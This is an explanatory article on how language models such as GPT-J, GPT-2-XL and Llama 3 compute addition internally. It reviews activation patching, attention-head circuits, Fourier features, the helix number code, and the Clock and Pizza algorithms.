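# Arithmetic mechanisms in small and large language models

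## How a language model adds two numbers in one pass

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given a calculation, it often writes out intermediate steps, but it can also answer a short problem immediately, for example by continuing "226 - 68 =" with 158. It computes that answer in a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from the input text to a prediction. The model learned to subtract from ordinary text, without anyone programming a routine for it. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have examined the internals of models to find the mechanism they learned.

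Some models add two numbers in one pass far more accurately than others. On additions of numbers up to 300, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, measured 97% correct answers for Llama 3 8B and 23% for the older and slightly smaller GPT-J. A larger model that adds better than a smaller one may use a better method or a more extensive version of the same one. What researchers learn from small models should carry over to large ones if the method stays the same, but they may have to start again with each generation if it changes.

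Most of the evidence comes from moderately sized open models, whose parts anyone can inspect: GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia (2.8 and 6.9 billion), the first LLaMA (7 billion), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Parameters are the numbers in a model that are adjusted during training. All of these models are transformers, the standard design for language models.

### From the prompt to the answer

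A transformer reads and writes text in units called tokens. For GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, "226 - 68 =" comes to four tokens: the first number, the minus sign, the second number and the equals sign. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J), and passes the four vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and GPT-J has 28. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector at each position:

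$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what attention adds, and $m_i^{l}$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because each part adds to the sum, they can isolate what any one part contributed and test how the answer changes when they remove or swap that contribution.

Information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads (16 in GPT-J and 32 in Llama 3 8B), which can copy information from earlier positions to later ones but not the reverse. The vector at "226" therefore can't contain information about 68, which comes later. The model makes its prediction from the vector at "=", so information about both numbers has to reach that last position in some form.

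An MLP works on one position at a time. GPT-J and Pythia use a simple version, which Nikankin and colleagues write as

$$h_{post} = \sigma\left(h_{in}W_{in}^{\top}\right), \qquad h_{out} = h_{post}W_{out}$$

where $h_{in}$ is the vector that the MLP reads, the $W$s are matrices fixed by training, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, one whose graph is not a straight line. Llama 3 has a gated MLP, which differs in the first step:

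$$h_{post} = \sigma\left(h_{in}W_{gate}^{\top}\right) \circ \left(h_{in}W_{in}^{\top}\right), \qquad h_{out} = h_{post}W_{out}$$

The sign $\circ$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, and each entry of $h_{post}$ is the activation of one neuron. In the simple MLP, a neuron computes one weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and applies $\sigma$ to it; in the gated MLP, it computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. In both designs, the second step is a sum over neurons, $h_{out}=\sum_n h_{post}^{n}v^{n}$, in which neuron $n$ adds its own fixed vector $v^{n}$, scaled by its activation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) did their closest analysis on GPT-J, although Llama 3.1 8B adds better, because GPT-J's simple neurons are easier to interpret.

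Each layer of the model adds to the vector at "=". After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. The model answers correctly if the token "158" has the highest logit, above close wrong answers such as "157" or "168".

### Why the numbers fit in one token

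The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, determines whether 226 is one token or three. The tokenizers of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3 keep each whole number as a single token up to a limit, which is about 1,000 for Llama 3. Nikankin and colleagues give a limit of 520 for both GPT-J and Pythia, while Kantamneni and Tegmark give 361 for GPT-J (counting numbers with a space in front) and 557 for Pythia 6.9B.

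Most researchers stay below the limit because each operand then sits at one known position and the model predicts the whole answer in one step, with a single probability. Neither is true of multi-digit numbers when a model splits them into digits. The first LLaMA does this, so the earliest study of these circuits, discussed below, could include it only by keeping to problems with one-digit results. Most of these studies leave out Qwen and Gemma, two other families of open models that also split numbers into digits.

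The restriction may affect the findings. People add long numbers digit by digit, carrying as they go. A model that receives 226 as a single token would have to recover the digits from the token's vector before it could do anything similar. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that studying models with a separate token for each digit might lead to different conclusions.

### How researchers test a component

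The main tool is activation patching: replacing a component's activity with its activity on another prompt, to see how the answer changes. Nikankin and colleagues run the model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and store what each head and MLP puts out. They run it again on "226 - 68 =", and overwrite one component at one position with the stored value. If the answer moves from 158 towards 38, that component carries something the answer depends on. Their score averages two ratios, how many times likelier the swap makes the other prompt's answer and how many times less likely it makes the original one, and subtracts 1:

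$$E=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{after}}{q_{before}}+\frac{p_{before}}{p_{after}}\right)-1$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the original answer and $q$ is the probability of the other prompt's answer. The score is 0 if the swap changes neither.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the swap matters. Putting activity from a correct run into a spoiled one tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while putting spoiled activity into a correct run tests whether the component is necessary. Suppose that one head carries 226 to the last position and another carries 68. In a run where both numbers are wrong, repairing one head doesn't restore the answer, because the other number is still wrong. In a correct run, spoiling either head ruins the answer. If two heads instead do the same job and either is enough, repairing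 one restores the answer but spoiling one doesn't ruin it, so a researcher who only spoils heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Swapping activations also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between "226 - 68 =" and "226 - 31 =" reveals the parts of the model that process the second operand and the result, but not the parts that detect the subtraction, because those do the same thing in both runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) stresses that results are sensitive to such details, and recommends altered prompts that still look like ordinary input to the model.

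Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component's activity to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measures how the model's performance changes. Most researchers prefer the average, since zero has no special meaning inside a network and may push the later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. It tested whether Llama 3 8B needs to exchange information between positions in its early layers by replacing each position's vector after those layers with an average over prompts that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. This removes all information about the other operands and keeps everything else. On three-number sums the model stayed almost as accurate as before, even when the replacement covered 15 layers. Four other ways of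 blocking the exchange, including averaging over random tokens, each reduced accuracy to zero. Those four results alone would have wrongly suggested that early exchange is essential. A loss of accuracy after ablation may therefore mean only that the ablation disrupted the model's normal processing, not that the model needs what was removed.

Linear probing tests what information a vector contains. Nikankin and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each layer and position to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 candidates from the vector alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A related method needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate vector, as if the forward pass ended there, and reads off the highest-scoring token. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) does this twice per layer,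 after attention and after the MLP, in two models of very different arithmetic ability. The two methods can give different results. In Llama 3 8B, a probe can extract the answer to a two-number problem from layer 16, whereas the output matrix ranks the answer to three-number sums among its top three tokens only from around layer 24. The tasks differ, so the layers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with the answer being present for several layers before it takes the form needed for output.

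Once researchers have a list of important components, which they call a circuit, they need to know how much of the behaviour it covers. That is its faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues replace everything outside the circuit with averages and compute

$$F(c)=\frac{NL(c)-NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M)-NL(\emptyset)}$$

where $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, $c$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $\emptyset$ the model with every component averaged away. Their circuit for Llama 3 8B scores 0.96. This does not mean that the circuit alone gets 96% of the problems right, because the correct token can come a close second and still score well. Mamidanna and colleagues use the same word for something stricter, the share of problems that the reduced model still answers correctly out of those the full model gets right. Scores from the two papers cannot go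 side by side.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that even a faithful circuit holds only for the kind of prompt tested and may not be the smallest circuit that would work. They add that backup heads, which take over when a main head fails, can make an important component look unnecessary.

### The circuit that the studies share

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) made the first map of the components involved. They gave GPT-J questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" in pairs that differed only in the numbers, and patched every MLP and attention block at every position. The effects were concentrated in the first MLP at the positions of the two operands and, at the last position, in attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. The researchers proposed that early layers process the numbers at their own positions,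 attention carries them to the end of the prompt, and later MLPs compute the result.

A component near the end could matter merely because it holds a copy of the operands. To rule this out, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs that have different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that carries the operands should still show an effect in these pairs, while one that carries the result should show little or none. The last-position MLPs in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (on a logarithmic scale) in the ordinary pairs, but only 4.4% when the result was held fixed. The effect of the attention blocks hardly changed. The MLP share fell similarly in Pythia 2.8B (43.2% to 5.8%), LLaMA 7B (36.1% to 7.5%) and Goat, a LLaMA trained further on arithmetic (33.5% to 7.4%), though the evidence for the last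 two is weaker because of the one-digit results.

Further tests indicated that the pattern is specific to arithmetic. The late MLPs' share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to find a number already in the prompt, and 4.2% for factual questions such as which country a capital belongs to. In layer 19, half of the 400 most important neurons for problems in numerals were also among the top 400 for the same kind of problem in number words. The overlap with factual questions was around 10%, the level expected by chance. Pythia 2.8B could barely handle problems with three numbers, and the cluster of late MLPs appeared for those problems only after extra training had raised accuracy to about 40%.

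Stolfo and colleagues treated each attention block as a whole, so they could not tell which heads carry the information. Nikankin and colleagues found that six of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication takes 20. Three heads serve all four operations. One in layer 16 attends to the first operand, one in layer 15 to the second, and one in layer 2 to the operator. The first MLP adds simple facts about each number to its representation. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100 and another to numbers that end in 8. The same general pattern held in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 70B, where a probe could read the answer only at the last position, and only from around the middle of the network.

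| Model | Layers | Answer readable from layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 28 | 17 | 61% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 16 | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 39 | 49% |

Two later studies reached the same conclusion using different methods. Mamidanna and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B can add three numbers almost as well as usual (0.995 on their measure) when the last position can attend to other positions only in layers 15 and 16. The important heads in those layers include the two that Nikankin and colleagues had linked to the operands. The head in layer 2 is missing because Mamidanna and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same operator, so the last position had the operator from the start and no head needed to fetch it.

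Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied three-digit sums in the same model by swapping the whole vector at the last position between two prompts. The swap never carried over the other prompt's answer at layers up to 16, but always did from layer 17 on. Switching off all attention from layer 18 onwards barely reduced accuracy, while switching it off from layer 17 reduced accuracy to almost zero. Yan counts layers from 1 and Mamidanna and colleagues count from 0, and after adjusting for this, both studies place the end of the transfer at the same layer.

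The older models fit this outline less well. In GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B the transfer takes seven or eight layers, compared with two in Llama 3, and the reduced model keeps only 65% and 62% of the additions that the full model gets right, compared with 85% for Llama 3 8B. Even in Llama 3, the reduced model is almost always wrong on word problems about cookies, which the full model almost always gets right. The outline is well supported for bare sums in these models, but it does not cover everything a model does with numbers.

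### Memory, heuristics and algorithms

Researchers disagree about what the late MLPs do with the two numbers once they have them. In principle, a network could memorise the answers, but it would need a separate entry for each of the roughly 90,000 additions with operands from 0 to 300. Having seen 226 + 68 would not help it with 226 + 69. A general algorithm is the opposite extreme, a single procedure that gives the right result for every input in its range, such as the column addition that children learn at school. A heuristic is between the two. It is a rule that holds for some of the inputs and narrows down the answer without determining it, such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" or "the result is even". Many such rules together can leave a single candidate, even though each is nearly useless on its own.

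Nikankin and colleagues argue that models work in this last way, through many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue for an algorithm, the Clock, which represents numbers as positions on circles and adds their angles. Both accept the circuit described in the previous paragraphs. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, too, heads in layers 9 to 14 bring the operands to the last position, and MLPs from layer 14 onwards build the result and write it out. This circuit is compatible with either view, and also with a good deal of memorisation.

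### Three levels at which to compare models

Two models can share a mechanism at three levels. They can share components, meaning that the same kinds of parts do the same jobs in the same order. They can share a number code, which is how a vector represents a number such as 226. Or they can share an algorithm, the steps that lead from the codes of two numbers to the code of their result. A more capable model might keep a weaker model's mechanism and refine it (extension) or solve the task with a different one (replacement). It might well extend the mechanism at one level and replace it at another.

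In practice, arithmetic mechanisms can match at one level and differ at another. Within Llama 3 8B, the four operations share the same general layout, yet Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it. Algorithms can also differ when the number code is much the same. Small one-layer transformers that learn to add on a circle, as one adds hours on a clock face, all use circular codes, but some follow the Clock algorithm and others follow one called Pizza. If networks that small arrive at two solutions, a model with billions of parameters could use several at once, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow for this in their own case. The number code can also force a change of algorithm. Gemma 2 9B, for example, receives numbers digit by digit and must do extra work to combine the digits.

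Kantamneni and Tegmark add that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. The circuit studies cannot show whether they do. Finding a few operand-copying heads in both GPT-J and Llama 3 70B would be good evidence that the two models move numbers around in the same way, but they could still process those numbers entirely differently afterward.

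## The view that models add by rotating circular number representations

One account of what the late MLPs do with the two operands comes from research on much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around to zero at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock. The networks learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle, adding two numbers by adding their angles.

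A circle suits modular addition because the numbers wrap around. Ordinary sums do not wrap around, but their last digit does, returning to 0 after 9. The last digit of a sum and its approximate size are enough to determine it. For example, a sum that ends in 8 and is near 110 must be 108. A model could therefore use circles for the last digit and a less precise representation for the size.

### Size and last digit in GPT-2-XL

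Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with both numbers at most 260. It then correctly answered 99.74% of the questions held back from training.

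When the researchers read off a prediction after every layer, the predictions gradually approached the correct answer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top prediction was rarely correct but often within 10 of the answer. To see why, they applied the output matrix to what each attention block and MLP added to the vector, which shows how much each component raises or lowers the score of every possible answer. Some components raised the scores of all numbers close to the answer. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by a number such as 2, 5 or 10. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and attention in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that differ from 108 by multiples of 5 and 10.

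A Fourier transform separates these two patterns by rewriting a curve as a sum of waves, each repeating after a fixed period. Here the curve is the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520, and the $k$-th wave has a period of $520/k$. Long waves (low frequencies) form a broad hump around the answer, while short waves (high frequencies) distinguish numbers by their remainders. Across the test questions, the short waves that stood out had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the sum of just the five largest waves peaked at 108.

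Neither short-period nor long-period waves are enough alone for the model to add correctly. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 2, the model still got the parity of the answer right 99.6% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, more than 96% of its answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct one in a bell curve.

They then removed either the long or the short waves from the output of every attention block, every MLP or both, with the boundary at a period of about 10. Accuracy changed as follows, from a starting point of 99.7%:

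| Waves removed from | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLPs thus supply the approximate size of the answer, and attention contributes more to the last digit. The model's errors fit this reading. It missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right when the MLPs lost their long waves, and it missed by less than 6 when attention lost its short waves. The MLPs also carry some information about the last digit, since accuracy falls much further when both the MLPs and attention lose their short waves than when only attention does.

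Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of sums might have created this mechanism, in which case it would reveal little about ordinary language models. Zhou and colleagues therefore examined GPT-J and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) without further training, giving them four worked examples in the prompt. Waves with the same short periods stood out in the last 15 layers of both models. This pattern is the only evidence for these two models, and it is weaker than the evidence from the removal experiments on GPT-2-XL.

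### What the model learns before it learns to add

Models seem to learn these circles from ordinary text. In several pretrained models, the embeddings of numbers (the fixed vectors that enter the first layer) already contain strong waves of periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Zhou and colleagues tested the importance of pretraining by training GPT-2-XL on the same sums from a random start. It reached 94.4% accuracy with no sign of short waves, and its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right one. The network had learned to approximate sums very closely but not to compute remainders. GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) reached only 54% from a random start, but it reached 100% in all five runs when it started with the pretrained model's embeddings and only its other parameters were random.

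Good number embeddings thus make addition much easier to learn. The experiment doesn't show that the circular part of the embeddings is responsible, because the researchers transplanted the embeddings whole, along with anything else they encode about numbers.

Inferring a mechanism from waves is also unreliable. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with four of the same authors, compared networks of different designs trained on the same text. An LSTM, an older type of language model, had a stronger wave of period 10 in its number embeddings than a transformer did. Yet a linear probe could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings better than chance, because numbers with the same last digit were so scattered that the groups overlapped. A visible wave is necessary for a usable code of this kind but does not guarantee one. Fu and colleagues cite the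 2024 paper among those that drew the inference too quickly. This criticism applies less to the removal experiments on GPT-2-XL, which changed the model's answers in the predicted way, but those experiments don't show how a vector encodes a number.

### A number as a point on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed an explicit formula for that code and tested whether ordinary pretrained models use it. They worked mainly with GPT-J, which correctly answers 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

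The study began with GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer, and found strong periodic patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. It also applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Along the leading direction, the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost on a straight line in order of size. This pattern breaks at 100, which is one reason the study is limited to two-digit operands.

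A point that moves steadily along a line while going round a circle traces a helix, like a spiral staircase. The proposed code combines one line with several circles:

$$h_a^{l} = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

Here $h_a^{l}$ is the vector for the number $a$ as it enters layer $l$, and $T_1$ to $T_k$ are the periods of the circles. With periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, $B(a)$ contains nine values: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each circle. The matrix $C$ assigns each value a direction in the model's 4,096-dimensional space. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalized helix because all the circles share one linear component.

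The choice of periods involved some judgement. The researchers included period 100 both because its wave was large and because people count in base ten. They acknowledge that the wave of period 2 stands out when they analyse 360 numbers but disappears when they analyse 361. They rely on later experiments to justify including both periods.

To find $C$, they used PCA to compress the vectors to 100 dimensions, fitted the nine values to the compressed vectors by linear regression, and converted the result back to full size. Because a regression can always find some best fit, they used activation patching to check that this fit preserves what the model uses. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the original number's vector, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. If the helix leaves out nothing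 important, the rise should match the rise from patching in the real vector.

They compared the helix with three alternatives: the nine leading PCA directions, the circles without the line, and a nine-term polynomial in $a$. The table gives the average logit increase for each on addition and five other tasks, at the layer where the increase was largest.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial | Real vector |
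|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

On addition problems, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real vector, PCA 73% and the polynomial 37%. PCA is the harder baseline to beat, because its nine directions capture more of the variation between the vectors than any other nine. The helix captures more of what matters for the sum, even though it captures less of that variation. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix and can follow any smooth trend, so its poor result indicates that the periodic part is essential. Removing the helix's linear part reduces the effect only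 slightly.

Several checks make it unlikely that the helix worked only because it was flexible. It still beat PCA when the researchers fitted it on 80% of the numbers and patched with the remaining 20%. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no useful effect on the model. Removing only the helix directions from a number's vector damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector, so GPT-J does not seem to have another number representation that it can use for addition.

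The helix does not capture everything about a number. PCA outperforms it on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The equation's answer is $a$, which requires no calculation, so a complete description of the number code should reproduce it easily. Yet the helix achieves only 68% of the real vector's effect on this task. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the helix is the code for addition and that other tasks may use additional structure.

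### Adding 37 and 58 by their angles

The Clock algorithm uses this code to add. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$, leaving out full turns. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on every circle:

| Period | 37 | 58 | Sum of the angles | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | an odd number |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | a multiple of 5 |
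| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 208.8° | 342° | 95, or 195 |

Two numbers below 100 can add up to as much as 198, but the circle of period 100 cannot distinguish 95 from 195. The linear part of the representation can resolve this ambiguity because it only has to separate answers that are 100 apart.

A network has no direct access to these angles. It stores their cosines and sines, and adding the stored values does not add the angles. The textbook formulas for the sum of two angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are

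$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

On the circle of period 10, 37 has cosine −0.309 and sine −0.951, and 58 has cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The first formula gives −0.095 − 0.905 = −1, and the second gives −0.294 + 0.294 = 0. The point (−1, 0) lies at 180°, the position of the digit 5. Every term in the formulas is the product of a value from one number and a value from the other, so a network that adds this way needs some way to multiply.

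The last step converts the position into a prediction. On each circle, a candidate answer $c$ scores $\cos(2\pi(a+b-c)/T)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ matches the sum. If all four circles count equally, 95 scores 4 in total. The neighbouring numbers 94 and 96 score only 1.1, but 85 and 105 score 3.8 because they differ from 95 only on the largest circle. The Clock is therefore much better at preventing errors of one than errors of ten, which are GPT-J's most common mistakes.

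### Why a model might prefer circles to a line

The code includes a line, and a model could add positions on it, but only with high precision. The sums from 0 to 198 take up 199 positions on the line, and an error of more than half a step gives the wrong answer. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the last digit is still right if the angle is off by up to 18°. On the circle of period 100, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart. But if the last digit is known to be 5, only 5, 15, 25 and so on remain possible, and these are again 36° apart. Together, the circles can therefore determine the answer exactly even though each is fairly imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to the way people add with decimal digits rather than with a slide rule.

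Researchers tested whether GPT-J adds numbers along a straight line. They fitted a line to its vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, after using PCA to reduce the vectors to 50 dimensions. The fit was very close, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, where 1 would be perfect. They then added pairs of numbers along the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

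The researchers present this result as preliminary, and they compared the line only with the whole of GPT-J, not with circles extracted from the same vectors. The result shows that GPT-J's line is too imprecise, but training might produce a better one. The GPT-2-XL that started from random parameters reached 94% by close approximation alone, although it was trained for 500 passes through a dataset consisting only of sums. The much smaller GPT-2-small barely passed 50% under similar training. Circles are probably not the only way to add accurately, but they appear to greatly reduce the training needed.

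### The four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark next used activation patching and path patching to find the components that carry out the algorithm. Path patching lets a changed component affect the final logits directly but blocks its influence on later components. A component whose total effect is mostly direct is writing the answer, while one whose effect is mostly indirect is producing information that later layers use.

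In the first stage, GPT-J encodes each operand as a helix at its own position. The helix fits much better after the first layer than before, which agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' earlier finding that the first MLP enriches the representation of each number.

Attention heads then bring the two helices to the last position. GPT-J has 448 heads, and patching 20 of them recovers 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 attend to the operands and output their helices, which later MLPs use. Nine of these heads are in layers 9 to 14, and the other two are in layers 16 and 18.

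The third stage, in layers 14 to 18, produces the helix of the sum, mostly through MLPs. The 11 MLPs in layers 14 to 27, excluding layers 15, 24 and 25, account for 95% of the effect of all 28 MLPs in the network. From layer 14 to layer 18, the outputs of these MLPs increasingly resemble the helix of $a+b$, and most of their effect on the answer is indirect. Four attention heads in layers 15 to 18 output the helices of both the operands and the sum, and may help build the sum's helix.

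From layer 19 on, the MLPs affect the logits more directly and their outputs look less like a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this as the final stage, in which the MLPs use the helix of the sum to raise the logit of the matching token. Five attention heads, one in layer 19 and four in layers 24 to 26, also contribute by attending to the last position and passing the helix of the sum to the output.

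These late heads may explain an apparent conflict with the results from GPT-2-XL, where attention seemed mainly responsible for the last digit. A head that passes on a finished sum adds the same short waves to the logits as a head that computes one. Removing the short waves from attention would lower accuracy in both cases, so we can't tell from Zhou and colleagues' experiment which component did the calculation. The conflict may also arise because the two models work differently.

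To check how they had classified the 20 heads, the researchers replaced the outputs of 16 with only the helices that each head's role required, and allowed all three helices for the other four. This preserved almost 80% of the effect of the heads' real outputs. The vector at the last position provides further support, because at some layers the nine-value helix of $a+b$ reproduces its effect better than 27 PCA directions do.

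The most detailed evidence concerns single neurons. Patching more than 440,000 neurons one by one would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient, a measure of how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the neuron's activity. They kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons, and set the rest to their averages. The reduced model still solved 80% of the prompts. They then described the input to each remaining neuron, before the non-linear function, as a mixture of lines and waves:

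$$N(a,b)=\sum_{t}c_{t}\,t+\sum_{t}\sum_{T}c_{Tt}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t-d_{Tt})\right)$$

Here $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, $T$ runs over the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the $c$s and $d$s are fitted separately for each neuron. When the fitted inputs replaced the real ones, the model performed about 75% as well. The formula has only 27 adjustable values per neuron for 10,000 sums, so memorising the sums cannot explain its success. The terms in $a$ and $b$ dominate in layers 14 to 18, and the terms in $a+b$ dominate from layer 19 on. The Clock account predicts this change, which occurs at the same layer as a change in the MLPs' outputs.

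### How the angles are combined

This evidence concerns the MLPs' inputs and outputs. A neuron's input is only a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so if helices describe the vector well, they should describe the neuron's input fairly well too. The calculation depends on what the neurons do with their inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs carry out the two trigonometric formulas, but they could not isolate this step. The original work on toy networks has the same gap. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues described the algorithm without explaining how the MLPs compute the values it requires.

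A network can get from two positions on a circle to their sum in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the Clock algorithm. A transformer with attention fixed to weight every position equally also placed the numbers on circles and got every answer right, but it used the Pizza algorithm.

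Pizza starts by averaging the two vectors instead of multiplying their entries. The average is the midpoint between two points on the circle, and it lies inside the circle, in the direction halfway between the two angles. For 37 and 58 on the circle of period 10, the midpoint lies at 270°, halfway between 252° and 288°. Doubling this angle gives 540°, or 180°, which is again the digit 5. The network can double an angle without multiplying, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$, and an MLP can easily compute absolute values. In general, the midpoint is

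$$\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right], \qquad w=\frac{2\pi}{T}$$

so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The regions around these lines look like slices of a pizza.

Pizza's weakness is the factor in front, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It shrinks to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For 37 + 52, the digits 7 and 2 are opposite each other on the circle of period 10, so the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Other circles can compensate. For example, 37 and 52 share a position on the circle of period 5, which is the best case for Pizza. In the fixed-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found accuracy of 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

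Researchers can use the same factor to tell the two procedures apart. The Clock gives a candidate $c$ a logit of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. Pizza multiplies this by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, so its logits also depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$. In the fixed-attention network, with one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%.

Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock procedure, while those with wider layers tended to learn Pizza. Many networks, including deeper ones, solved the task without using circles at all. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 12% or lower in those with two to four layers. These networks were trained only on modular sums and never learned to represent numbers from text, so the percentages are weak evidence about GPT-J.

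The two procedures may differ less than they first appeared to. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at the inputs to groups of neurons. These inputs formed nearly identical flat discs in the Clock and Pizza networks.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments show that GPT-J uses circular codes of the operands and of the sum, but the experiments don't distinguish the Clock from Pizza. GPT-J's MLPs have no built-in multiplication, so something like Pizza would be a natural candidate for the step from the operands' codes to the sum's. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that a helix fits the sum less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J or Pythia 6.9B.

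More recently, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons in that Llama model that appear to carry out the missing step. They searched at the last position for small sets of directions that carry each operand or the result, and tested them by swapping their content between prompts. For questions about hours, weekdays and months, they could swap either operand with over 95% success just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, their success at swapping operands dropped sharply, and they could swap the result instead. The pattern for plain addition was similar but less clear.

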